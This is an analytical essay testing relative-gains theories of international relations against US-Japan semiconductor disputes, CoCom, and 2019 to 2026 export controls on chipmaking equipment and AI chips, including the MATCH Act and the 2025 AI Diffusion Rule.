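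Japanese companies' share of world chip sales peaked at about half in 1988 and had fallen to about a tenth by 2019. The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement caused little of this decline. South Korean companies took over much of the memory market, while American companies prospered in processors, a market they had never lost. The Heritage Foundation's *Let the U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement Expire* argued in 1996 that the agreement had contributed little to the American recovery and had badly hurt computer makers. The agreement's market-share target lapsed that summer.

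### The sale of Fairchild to Fujitsu

In October 1986, just after the agreement, the Japanese company Fujitsu offered to buy most of Fairchild Semiconductor, a pioneer of the American chip industry. Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger objected, and Fujitsu withdrew in March 1987. The government never formally blocked the sale and had no clear legal power to do so. Congress gave the president that power in 1988.

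Fairchild already had a foreign owner, Schlumberger, a company with French roots, so opposition to foreign control alone doesn't explain why American officials objected to the sale. The buyer came from Japan, the one ally that was overtaking American chipmakers, and Tucker's model of catching up predicts an objection in that case. This is better evidence for relative gains than the Semiconductor Agreement, because the American side preferred no sale to any sale on offer. But American officials were also angry about Japan's closed market for supercomputers, and the threat to the sale gave them leverage in that dispute.

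### Fighters, satellites and television

Michael Mastanduno's *Do Relative Gains Matter?* (1991) examined three disputes from 1989 and 1990 in which American officials feared that Japan was using industrial policy to overtake the United States. Mastanduno found that this fear of Japan's relative gains shaped policy in only two of the disputes, and attributed the difference to who controlled the decision in Washington.

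The dispute over the FSX fighter was the only one about a joint project. Japan had wanted to build its own aircraft, but the Pentagon persuaded it to work with an American company on one based on the F-16. After the two governments signed a memorandum in November 1988, members of Congress and the Commerce Department objected that Japan would use American know-how to build a civilian aircraft industry. The new president, George H. W. Bush, reopened the deal. The revised terms limited Japan's access to sensitive software, secured about 40 percent of production work for American companies, and improved American access to what the Japanese learned. Congress passed further restrictions, but Bush vetoed them, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding the veto.

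Fear of Japan's gain changed the terms of the deal but did not stop the project. The Pentagon and State Department, which valued the alliance more than the aircraft industry did, did not want to cancel it. The new terms also brought more work and technology to the United States, so an official who only wanted a larger American share would have asked for much the same. The limits on sharing software are a clearer sign of relative-gains concern, because withholding code from Japan brought the United States no direct benefit.

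Fukuyama and Oh (1993), in *The U.S.-Japan Security Relationship After the Cold War*, later recommended that the United States stop developing weapons with Japan. They argued that Japanese companies made military and civilian products in the same factories, so American technology from projects like the FSX would inevitably spread to Japan's civilian industry. American defense contractors, meanwhile, were poorly placed to use any Japanese technology they received in return. Japan could instead make American designs under license or develop its own, though developing its own would hardly slow its progress.

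In the satellite dispute, Japan's government was buying Japanese satellites to build up an industry that could later compete with the leading American producers. Washington named satellites as a priority under a 1988 trade law that gave the trade representative a deadline and the power to threaten sanctions. In 1990, Japan agreed to let foreign companies compete for its non-experimental government satellites. The demand for open bidding satisfied both free traders and officials worried about Japan. Opening the market gave American companies sales and took away the protected orders on which Japan's industry depended, so the outcome alone does not show which of these Washington wanted more.

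High-definition television (HDTV) had similar advocates but a different result. Japan and Europe were investing heavily in it, and American supporters of a public program worried about much more than television sets. Rhonda Crane compared HDTV to part of a food chain, linked to many other industries, and saw it as a chance to secure the country's technology base. The Pentagon's research agency wanted to fund it, but Bush's economic advisers, who opposed letting the government pick industries, controlled the decision and refused a larger program.

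The refusal turned out well. American companies developed a digital system that overtook Japan's analog one. Cynthia Beltz, a critic of industrial policy, argued in 1993 that planners could not foresee consumer tastes or the pace of technical change, and the HDTV case supports her argument. It also shows why concerns about relative gains are hard to act on. Officials have to rely on a forecast of who will gain more, and the alarmed forecast about HDTV was wrong.

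The HDTV case shows that officials can fear an ally's gain for years without changing policy. It does not test whether states refuse profitable cooperation, because nobody proposed a joint program with Japan. The same administration reopened the FSX deal, where Congress and the Commerce Department had forced their way into the decision. They did not do so on HDTV, and the administration stayed out.

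### Japan's view of its ally and of China

Japan also worried about relative gains. Heginbotham and Samuels (1996), in *Mercantile Realism and Japanese Foreign Policy*, found that it worried much more about them in trade and investment with Western Europe and the United States, its most important ally, than with China, its most important potential military challenger. Japan became China's largest trading partner, apart from Hong Kong, and its largest aid donor. If states mainly fear that a partner will turn its gains into military power, Japan should have guarded its trade with China and worried less about trade with the United States.

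Japan's restrictions on American business went back decades. A 1950 law and other controls kept out most American products and capital. As Japan relaxed these, officials and companies replaced them with obscure standards, customs obstacles and rigged bidding for public contracts. Japan also used the alliance to protect its industries. When the American chipmaker Texas Instruments tried to enter Japan in the 1960s, a leading Japanese newspaper suggested that pressing the matter might endanger Japan's support for American security policy.

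Heginbotham and Samuels call this mercantile realism, a strategy that treats technological and industrial strength as the basis of national security. Such a state is most threatened by partners that compete in the most advanced industries, whether or not they are friendly. By this logic, the United States was a greater threat to Japan in the early 1990s than China was, because American companies made the chips, computers and aircraft that Japan wanted to make itself, while China bought Japanese machines and sold cheap goods.

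The pattern is hard to reconcile with Grieco's expectation that k, the weight a state gives to its partner's lead, is lower with a long-term ally than with an adversary. It fits Tucker's emphasis on how close the partners are in capability. A simpler explanation is that Japanese manufacturers had more to lose from American competitors than from Chinese ones, and would have lobbied for protection from the Americans even if nobody in Tokyo had thought about national power. Heginbotham and Samuels tested only realist theories and left open whether domestic politics would explain the pattern better.

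Washington long accepted this one-sided arrangement. In 1953, the United States produced nearly half of the world's manufactures, its economy was more than ten times as large as Japan's, and it wanted Japan strong enough to stay out of the Soviet camp. This fits Gowa's argument that an ally's gain adds to one's own security. Washington stopped tolerating the arrangement as Japan caught up. In *Industrial Competitiveness and American National Security*, Borrus and Zysman (1990) warned that Japan, with half the population, was investing more in industry than the United States, and that foreign suppliers could restrict technologies the American military needed. They feared that Washington would lose the leverage that had made its allies cooperate.

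Fukuyama and Oh were less alarmed about the chips themselves. They regarded DRAM as a fairly low-value component with many alternative suppliers, so they saw dependence on foreign memory as one bottleneck among several in a military build-up. Seven years earlier, American officials had described DRAM as the key to the future.

### CoCom and the cost of a common enemy

While the allies argued about each other's gains, they also had to divide the losses from not trading with the Soviet bloc. They did this through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which began work in 1950 and eventually included Japan, Australia and every NATO member except Iceland. It kept common lists of weapons and advanced technology that members would not sell to communist countries unless every other member agreed. CoCom had no treaty, and each government enforced the lists through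 its own law.

A broad embargo cost Western Europe more than the United States because Western Europe had older and larger markets in the East. European governments pressed for shorter embargo lists, and usually got them, but they stayed in CoCom for more than forty years. On a simple relative-gains view, they should have resisted any list that hurt them more than the Americans. They accepted the unequal sacrifice because they shared an enemy with the United States, as long as the list covered goods that most members considered dangerous.

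Cooperation broke down when Washington tried to go further. In 1982, the Reagan administration forbade European companies to use American technology in equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy told their companies to honor the contracts, even though the Soviet Union was their enemy too. They wanted the gas and the orders, and they objected to an American law that applied to companies in Europe. The United States was still selling grain to the Soviet Union, so Europeans could easily complain that Americans preferred others to make the sacrifices. Washington lifted the ban within months.

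The rivalry between allies in CoCom was mainly about lost sales. If an American company could not sell a machine tool to Moscow but a Japanese one could, the American company would lose the order and the Soviet Union would still get the tool. Each government therefore had a commercial as well as a military reason to insist that its allies follow the same rules. The same complaint arose again over the controls on Dutch and Japanese chip equipment.

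In 1987, the public learned that Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. Congress imposed trade sanctions on both companies, and Japan tightened its export law. The dispute was about leakage, since Congress would have cared little about the profit on a few machine tools if the buyer had not been the Soviet navy. But it came in the same year as the chip tariffs and the Fairchild affair, and members of Congress already angry about Japanese trade had no reason to treat the issues separately.

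CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The FSX and HDTV disputes had broken out as the Soviet threat was fading, which fits the view that a common rival lowers k, the sensitivity of states to relative gains. But Japan's economic rise peaked in the same years, so the timing cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

### Famous disputes and ordinary trade

Researchers study the FSX and the Semiconductor Agreement because they were dramatic. They rarely study the many deals that allies signed without asking who gained more. Looking only at disputes is therefore a poor way to estimate how often relative gains matter, although it can show how they matter when they do.

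Kunkel reports that the average American tariff fell to 3.5 percent by the mid-1990s and that import volume grew 6.2 percent a year from 1965 to 1995, even as America's lead over its allies shrank. The remaining protection did not favor the industries that worried security officials. Non-tariff barriers covered 70 percent of textiles and clothing and 57 percent of basic metals in 1993, compared with 25 percent of manufacturing as a whole. Wages in 21 specially protected sectors averaged about 30 percent below the manufacturing average. This pattern looks much more like the result of domestic interests than of a struggle for technological leadership.

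The figures are not decisive, as Kunkel admits, and a defender of Grieco could reply that relative gains should matter only in the few industries that affect national power. The record supports this narrower claim better. Chips, fighter aircraft and satellites drew unusual American attention, and Japan guarded the same kinds of industry. But even in these industries, the 20 percent target remained a single case. Smith called the agreement a one-time negotiation and was not proud of it.

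Kunkel also objects that realists can explain allies' behavior whether they cooperate or not. Gowa's theory predicts that Cold War allies will trade freely, while Grieco's predicts that they will hold back.

Fairchild is the clearest case of Washington preferring no deal with an ally, but the deal was a company takeover, and the main loser when it failed was a foreign seller. In the larger bargains between governments, the main effect of American fears was that Japan had to concede more. None of these disputes included an improved offer that would have left the United States better off and Japan further ahead, which would have been the most telling test of concern about relative gains.

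## Allied makers of chip equipment and memory under American controls, 2019 to 2026

The oldest of the AI disputes concerns one extreme-ultraviolet scanner, worth about $150 million. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to ship it to a customer in China. American officials pressed the Dutch to stop the sale, and the government did not renew the license when it expired in June 2019. ASML has never sold an extreme-ultraviolet scanner in China.

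The refusal did the Netherlands little economic harm at the time, because ASML had more orders for the scanners than it could fill and could sell any machine that did not go to China to another customer. The refusal also had a basis in rules the Dutch had already accepted under the Wassenaar Arrangement, the looser successor to CoCom. The arrangement lists such equipment among the goods its members should control, though each government decides on its own licenses.

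### The controls of October 2022 and the allies' response

On October 7, 2022, BIS restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. Neither the Netherlands nor Japan had agreed to do the same, so Applied Materials and Lam Research, two of the largest American toolmakers, lost customers that ASML and Tokyo Electron could still serve. Lam expected to lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion of sales in 2023. ASML expected the rules to affect about 5 percent of its order backlog, and only indirectly.

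Washington wanted its allies to follow, but Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, thought his company had already made sacrifices. In December 2022 he told a Dutch newspaper that ASML made about 15 percent of its sales in China while American toolmakers made 25 percent or more, and that the ban on its best scanners had helped American companies selling alternative technology. This is technically plausible, because a factory without extreme-ultraviolet scanners can still make very fine circuits by splitting each pattern over several exposures. Each extra round requires more etching and deposition, and Lam and Applied sell the equipment for both. Wennink was complaining that an ally had gained more, though he spoke for a company rather than a government.

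The United States could want its allies to join its controls without being concerned about relative gains. Suppose states A and B would each gain 10 in security if both stopped selling tools to a rival, C, but A would lose 6 in sales and B would lose 8. A would end up with 4 and B with 2. If A stops alone, C buys much of what it needs from B, and A and B each gain only 2 in security. A still loses 6 in sales and ends up at −4, while B gains 3 in new sales and ends up at 5.

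B prefers staying out (5) to joining (2), and A badly wants B to join, although both have a sensitivity coefficient of zero. A could pay B slightly more than 3 to join and still do better than it would alone. It could also threaten B with a loss of more than 3 for staying out.

In January 2023, American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an unpublished understanding. Japan began requiring licenses for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July, and the Netherlands did the same in September for ASML's more advanced immersion scanners. These scanners use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light, an older technology than extreme ultraviolet, and pass it through water to sharpen the image. Neither rule named China. Washington saw gaps in both rules because they mainly covered particular machines, whereas the American rules also covered particular customers.

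In October 2023 BIS tried to close one gap itself by claiming authority over sales of two older ASML immersion models to advanced Chinese factories. The Dutch government accepted the restriction but wanted to apply it itself, so in September 2024 it added the models to its own export control list and took over the licensing.

BIS made a similar trade on a larger scale in December 2024. It extended the foreign direct product rule to certain chipmaking equipment made abroad, even if the equipment's only American element was a chip made with American technology. Almost every modern machine contains such a chip. BIS exempted more than thirty countries, including the Netherlands and Japan but not South Korea or Taiwan. Companies in the exempt countries needed only their own governments' permission.

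The exemption suggests that BIS was mainly worried about what China could buy, rather than about allied gains. BIS rewarded the Netherlands and Japan for adopting comparable controls, even though they have the strongest toolmakers outside the United States. A government worried about falling behind its allies would have been toughest on those two.

### Who sold what in China

Allied companies say the controls cost them more than they cost American companies, and American companies say allied companies took the sales that American ones gave up. Sales figures can help test both complaints. The table shows the percentage of each company's revenue that came from China, according to its annual reports. Tokyo Electron's financial year begins in April of the year shown, Applied's ends in October, and Lam's ends in June.

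| Year | ASML | Tokyo Electron | Applied Materials | Lam Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 15 | about 28 | 33 | 35 |
| 2022 | 14 | about 24 | 28 | 31 |
| 2023 | 26 | about 44 | 27 | 26 |
| 2024 | 36 | about 42 | 37 | 42 |

Wennink was right about 2022, when China accounted for half as large a share of ASML's sales as of Applied's or Lam's. In 2023, the first full year of the American controls, China's share of sales nearly doubled at the two allied companies and fell slightly at the American ones. ASML's sales in China rose from €2.9 billion to €7.3 billion, while Applied's stayed at about $7.2 billion.

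Most of ASML's increase did not come at American expense, so it supports the American complaint less strongly than it appears to. No American company makes lithography scanners for advanced chips, and a Chinese factory that bought one from ASML was therefore not turning down a machine from Applied Materials. ASML was filling old Chinese orders while customers elsewhere postponed theirs, and Chinese companies were stockpiling before the Dutch rule took effect.

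Tokyo Electron is the better test because it competes directly with Lam in etching and with Applied in deposition. Its Chinese revenue grew by about half that year, and some of the increase probably came from orders that American companies could no longer accept. But the jump in China's share of its revenue exaggerates the shift, because a slump in memory chips cut its sales to other countries.

By 2024 the American companies had caught up, mostly by selling tools for older kinds of chips. In October 2025 the House of Representatives' select committee on China reported that the five largest toolmakers, these four and the American company KLA, had sold $38 billion of equipment to Chinese customers in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022. The three American companies made slightly more than half of these sales. The committee also found that, because American, Dutch and Japanese rules differed,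 foreign companies had been able to supply some Chinese customers that American companies could not. The American complaint is therefore sound for certain customers, but American companies did not lose the Chinese market as a whole.

China's share of revenue fell again in 2025, to 30 percent at Applied and 34 percent at Lam. *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (Chen 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites ASML's annual report for a Chinese share of 29.1 percent, or €9.52 billion, and reports that ASML forecasts about 20 percent for 2026. An anonymous explainer, *Bolting the door on China's chipmaking machines*, puts the three American toolmakers' 2025 revenue from China at about $19 billion, which is consistent with their own accounts.

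The American companies thus have more money at stake than ASML, but the Netherlands has more at stake relative to the size of its economy. ASML's Chinese revenue equals about 0.8 percent of Dutch GDP, and the American companies' about 0.06 percent of American GDP. Revenue is a crude measure of what a country would lose, since much of it pays for parts from abroad, but the difference is large enough that equal restrictions would still burden the Dutch economy more.

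### South Korean factories in China

The controls are difficult for South Korea because its chipmakers already had factories in China. Samsung makes flash memory, which stores data without power, in Xi'an. SK Hynix makes ordinary working memory in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian. It agreed to buy the Dalian factory from Intel for $9 billion in 2020 (AsiaOne, *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions*, 2026) and took it over shortly before the October 2022 controls.

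Memory factories need new equipment every few years to stay competitive, and much of that equipment is American. Washington first gave the Korean companies a one-year waiver, then in 2023 gave them standing authorizations to receive approved equipment without separate licenses. In August 2025 the Commerce Department announced it would withdraw the authorizations, which it called a "Biden-era loophole." Annual licenses with quantity limits replaced them. The department said it would let the factories keep running but did not intend to license expansion or upgrades.

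Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who heads BIS, defended the withdrawal as closing loopholes that put American companies at a competitive disadvantage. The department pointed out that no American-owned chip factory in China had the same privilege. Kessler was openly objecting to an advantage that an ally's companies had over American ones. The withdrawal removed that advantage without giving American chipmakers anything new, and it put some sales by American toolmakers at risk. But the limit on expansion also helped keep advanced production out of China, and a government that wanted mainly to weaken Korean companies would probably not have licensed their factories to continue.

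South Korea also had no exemption when BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. Analysts expected Samsung to suffer most, because SK Hynix sold nearly all of its output to Nvidia and other American customers.

The clearest conflict between American aims came in 2026. Solidigm, SK Hynix's American subsidiary, planned to spend about $45 billion on two flash-memory factories in Marcy, New York, and perhaps $100 billion over time. Like other Korean companies during that year's tariff talks, the company was under pressure to invest in the United States. It wanted to help pay for the factories by producing more, and more advanced, memory in Dalian, China, which required American equipment and licenses.

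Solidigm's executives met Commerce officials nearly ten times from late August, according to AsiaOne. At the first meeting, Kessler and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, appeared excited about the New York factories. By late October, Kessler maintained that the United States did not want more American tools used to expand or upgrade production in China, though the department had not formally denied a license. The Treasury, which would have had to waive its own restrictions on investment in China, was waiting for Commerce to decide.

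In early December Solidigm dropped the New York plan, two people told Reuters, and the state governor's office confirmed it. Reuters' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026) adds that the licenses had still not been granted and that a slowdown in the flash-memory market contributed to the decision. Prices fell in November, and the research firm TrendForce expects supply to exceed demand in 2027, so Solidigm might have postponed the factories even with the licenses. The company says it is still considering locations around the world.

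American officials were eager for SK Hynix to grow in New York, even though it already led the world in high-bandwidth memory. They objected only to its growth in Dalian. Washington gave up a large investment from a treaty ally, which resembles the refusal that realists predict. But if the company had offered to build the same factories without the Chinese expansion, Lutnick and Kessler would have had every reason to accept, even though the gap between Korean and American gains would have been much the same.

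Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, concludes from the case that by seeking Korean investment while also wanting Korean companies to give up business in China, Washington weakens the companies whose money and cooperation it needs. This was unusually visible in the Dalian plan because one factory was supposed to help finance the other.

### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, members of Congress proposed replacing case-by-case pressure on allies with a deadline. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, would have the administration identify the equipment that China cannot yet make in quantity at comparable quality. The administration would then ask the countries that produce it to stop selling it to China and to restrict servicing of machines in the most advanced Chinese factories.

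The bill's first version names all immersion DUV scanners, regardless of performance, and several etching and deposition tools, including kinds that American companies sell. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies ASML and Japan's Nikon and Canon as the main targets. It says the bill aims to close gaps that let China buy advanced tools from other suppliers and put American producers at a disadvantage.

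The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a revised bill on April 22, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*. The revised bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), gives allies more time but contains more about American companies.

| | As introduced, April 2 | Committee text, April 22 |
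|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to adopt matching controls | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest possible extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| License applications for controlled sales | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Ban on extensions that harm the American technological lead over allied companies | No | Yes |

If an ally misses the deadline, the Commerce Department must impose American controls on that country's equipment. The department could claim jurisdiction over the machines directly, restrict what foreign companies may do with American components, or remove the exemptions that allied countries have now. ASML is vulnerable to the restriction on components because its scanners use light sources that it makes in San Diego. The controls would also cover repairs, software updates and remote advice at the restricted factories. BIS would write to the heads of the foreign companies to explain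 their obligations and the penalties.

The administration could lift the controls once an ally adopted equivalent ones, and would have to reimpose them within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened its rules. The law would expire after five years. Both versions exclude existing factories in China owned by companies from outside China and the other countries of concern, so the new controls would not apply to Samsung's and SK Hynix's present sites. The two companies would still need the annual licenses that BIS already requires.

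Supporters of the MATCH Act see allied sales as the main weakness of American policy. FDD Action's *H.R. 8170/S. 4281, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware* (2026), an endorsement by a group that lobbies for a tougher line on China, calls this weakness the "allied gap." The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), the companion bill, lists two Republican sponsors, Pete Ricketts and Jim Risch, and two Democrats, Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer.

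The bill was close to becoming law but had not done so by December 5, 2026. In July, lawmakers moved to add it and two other export-control measures to the annual defense bill, which Congress always passes, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). On December 3, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval the sponsors needed and that congressional leaders might publish the defense bill within days.

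Press accounts in December still gave the deadline as 150 days. If the president signed the bill at the end of the year, allies would have until about the end of May 2027 under that deadline, or late August under the committee's version.

### Europe's objections

By June, Dutch ministers had made two trips to Washington over the US bill to curb ASML's sales, and *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (NL Times, 2026) described the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, as irritated after the latest talks. In September, Prime Minister Rob Jetten was confident of a compromise, according to *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten* (The Hague Insider, 2026). But on November 26, Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*,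 2026).

On December 2, before a technology summit in Paris, Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise," unilateral and "extra-jurisdictional." Reuters' *Dutch PM calls proposed US curbs on chipmaking exports to China* (2026) reports that he planned to discuss it with President Trump at the G20 meeting in Miami. Beside him, French President Emmanuel Macron said, without naming the United States, that Europe must show solidarity when a member state comes under economic pressure. Two days later Jetten announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

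Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on November 30, according to a Politico report cited in Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Germany has its own stake because Zeiss and Trumpf supply essential parts to ASML. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said that allies had to agree on controls rather than impose them, and that there was "no leakage" from Europe.

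Šefčovič and the bill's sponsors are partly talking about different things. The sponsors object to sales that ASML makes to Chinese customers openly and with Dutch permission. Better European enforcement would not satisfy them, because they want different rules.

Estimates of ASML's losses under the MATCH Act vary. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of the company's sales are at risk, which would be nearly all of its Chinese business. According to 葉's Taiwanese news report *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (2026), JPMorgan expects ASML to lose about 10 percent of its revenue in 2028. If China still accounted for a fifth of ASML's sales by then, the loss would be half of its business there. Service contracts make the outcome harder to predict. Chen notes that servicing and upgrades brought in a quarter of ASML's worldwide revenue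 in 2025.

The Dutch also dispute that the bill would work. Their parliament warned American lawmakers that it could undermine the lead it was meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). The argument is that Chinese factories cut off from ASML would have to buy Chinese scanners, however poor, and would help their makers improve them. The bill's sponsors answer that China is trying to build its own scanners anyway, and that foreign machines let its factories make advanced chips in the meantime. Analysts expect China to reproduce immersion DUV technology no earlier than about 2030, according to *Bolting the door on China's chipmaking machines*. If that is right, the law would hold China back for perhaps three years, or less if it sped up Chinese toolmakers.

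### Two ways to close a gap

The MATCH Act would order the Commerce Department to tighten restrictions on American chip equipment whether or not allies tighten theirs. Its sponsors would accept lost American sales as long as China could not buy the same tools elsewhere, which makes sense only if China is the main concern. If Washington cared mainly about the gap between American and allied toolmakers, it could close that gap by loosening its own controls and letting Lam and Applied sell to the same Chinese customers as Tokyo Electron.

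The bill's choice of targets suggests the same. Tucker's model predicts the most friction over technologies in which an ally is catching up with the United States, but the bill's best-known target is immersion lithography, in which ASML's main rival is Nikon and no American company competes.

The Dutch government also objects mainly to its own losses, not to the gap. It fears a loss to the country's largest technology company and the loss of its right to decide what that company may export. It would object to both even if its sensitivity coefficient were zero. Zeiss did warn of a disproportionate burden on European companies, much as Wennink had in 2022. But a government that minded only the gap could ask Washington to cut American sales further, and Dutch ministers have instead asked Congress to drop the bill.

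Most of the quarrel is therefore about how to divide the cost of weakening China, and about who decides. It resembles the disputes in CoCom more than those over Japanese chips. In the A and B example, Washington could have paid B but chose to threaten it. The committee text includes a request for the administration to assess what further incentives allies might need, but no money for them. Offering compensation for ASML's lost sales would be a useful test, because a government concerned about the cost should accept a large enough offer, while one defending its right to decide might still refuse.

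The main evidence on the other side is the committee's ban on the Commerce Department giving allies more time in a way that would "harm the technology leadership of United States companies in relation to" allied ones. This part of the bill fits Grieco's expectation that states can feel an ally's progress as a loss even when the ally is helping. But American toolmakers had long asked Washington to bind their foreign competitors by the same rules, so the clause may owe more to them than to any fear of the Netherlands or Japan. It also governs only an extension of at most 60 days, and it would not stop Washington from making an agreement with an ally that met the deadline.

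## Ranking countries for AI chips: the three-tier rule of January 2025 and what replaced it

Besides controlling the chip equipment that allies could sell to China, Washington tried in January 2025 to control which AI chips allies could buy. A week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a license to send advanced AI chips to any country, and sorted countries by how easily their companies could get a license or qualify for an exemption.

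Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply, but the Trump administration withdrew the rule two days earlier, so they never had to follow the limits. The text is still useful evidence because in it American officials quantified how much computing power they were willing to let other countries have.

### Three groups of countries

The favored group consisted of the United States and eighteen others: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A company based in one of these countries could buy chips for use there without a license if it certified that it would not pass them on to companies from outside the group. According to BIS, a member country needed government measures against leakage and companies that would use advanced AI to serve the security and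 foreign-policy interests it shared with the United States.

Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, stayed under a presumption of denial. The remaining countries went into a middle group with a cap on chips. This group included Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India and Singapore, as well as the UAE and Saudi Arabia, whose chip licenses later became part of larger data-center deals.

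The line between the favored and middle groups did not follow America's alliances. Of America's 31 NATO allies, 12 were in the favored group and 19 in the middle one. Taiwan and Ireland were in the favored group even though they have no defense treaty with the United States. This fits poorly with Gowa's theory, in which Washington should want its treaty allies to gain.

The ranking fits Tucker's account even less well, because that account predicts the most resistance to allies that are catching up. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, France, Britain and the Netherlands were the most likely future competitors in some part of AI, and BIS capped none of them. Most of the NATO members it did cap were much further behind. Krasner's account fits better, since several of the favored countries made products the United States needed, such as memory chips or lithography scanners. But it does not explain why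 BIS capped Poland and not New Zealand.

The rule also covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone needs to run a copy of it. Developers would have needed a license to export the unpublished weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS knew of no model with openly published weights above that threshold. Companies from the favored countries were exempt if they met security standards, while those from the middle group faced a presumption of denial. Customers could still use such models over the internet.

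BIS extended this control to foreign models trained on chips subject to American rules. A French company that trained a large enough closed model in France on Nvidia chips would have needed American permission to give the weights to a Polish partner. Approved data-center companies also had to promise not to train models of that size outside the favored countries, though they could run such models there and fine-tune them up to a limit.

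Piotr Sankowski, a computer scientist at the University of Warsaw, concluded that capped countries "should forget about developing their own superintelligence" (Notes from Poland, 2025). This is a blunt but fair reading of what the rule allowed.

### What Poland could buy

BIS set its limits in total processing performance, a measure that multiplies the number of operations a chip performs per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800. The national cap of 790 million therefore comes to about 50,000 H100-equivalents. Converted in the same way, the limits for Poland would have been these:

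| Route | Limit in H100-equivalents | Counted toward the national cap |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed orders by all buyers together | 50,000 for 2025 to 2027 | Yes |
| The same, after an agreement with Washington | Up to 100,000 | Yes |
| Small orders without a license | 1,700 per buyer per year | No |
| An approved national company | 320,000 by 2027 | No |
| An approved company from a favored country | 7 percent of its worldwide total | No |

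If ten unrelated Polish companies had each placed small orders totaling 1,700 chips a year for three years, they would have bought 51,000, slightly more than the national cap.

An approved national company could have bought far more. Its limit rose each quarter, from 40,000 at the start of 2025 to 100,000 by the end of that year, 270,000 by the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027. BIS did not say how many companies per country could be approved, so two Polish companies might have installed 640,000 between them. The cap of 50,000 mainly limited buyers that BIS had not vetted. BIS said it wanted the cap to encourage companies to seek approval.

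In return for approval, the company had to guard its buildings and networks to American government standards, cut its ties to the Chinese military, remove certain Chinese equipment, and report its stock of chips and its customers twice a year. The two governments also needed an arrangement, and if either ended it, the company could lose its status. A Polish company that accepted these terms would have had plenty of chips, but it would have depended on later American administrations, which could have stopped its supply.

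One sentence in the rule comes close to stating a concern with relative position. BIS explained that it had set the limits for national companies about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it thought necessary to train the most advanced models. This tied the limits to a moving frontier that was largely American. If BIS had worried only about dangerous uses, a fixed limit would have been more natural, since a model that can help design a weapon is no safer because a better one exists.

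BIS answered that controls on older models were pointless because foreign sources could supply models of similar strength, and that officials needed time to understand the risks of each new generation before it spread. That is a reasonable argument for delay, but the delay applied to Poland and not to France, and BIS did not explain in the rule why a frontier cluster would have been riskier in Warsaw than in Paris.

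### The half kept at home

Companies from the favored countries could apply for a single approval to build data centers almost anywhere. In return, they had to accept limits on where they put their chips. Take an American cloud company that owns 1,000,000 H100-equivalents:

- It must keep at least 500,000 in the United States.
- It may put at most 250,000 outside the favored countries.
- It may put at most 70,000 in any one middle-group country.

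The company would have to build in at least four middle-group countries to use all 250,000, because three could take only 210,000. It could then put another 250,000 in favored countries such as Germany or Japan. If it built nothing in the middle group, it could put all 500,000 of its foreign chips in Germany.

The requirement to keep half at home looks like a rule about relative gains, because it limits the foreign share without limiting the foreign total. An American company could place ten times as many chips in allied countries as before, as long as it kept at least as many in the United States as in all of those countries together. The requirement applied only to American companies. An approved German company had to observe the limits of 25 and 7 percent, but it did not have to keep any chips in Germany.

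The supply of electricity at home determines whether the requirement would have hurt the United States. Suppose the company has 500,000 chips at home and wants 600,000 abroad. If it can find power for another 50,000 in Virginia, it can move 50,000 of the foreign chips there and have 550,000 on each side. The United States then gains what its allies lose, as in any dispute over shares. If Virginia has no more power, the company has to give up 100,000 foreign chips. Only this second case resembles Grieco's refusal, because the United States gets nothing in exchange except a smaller gap.

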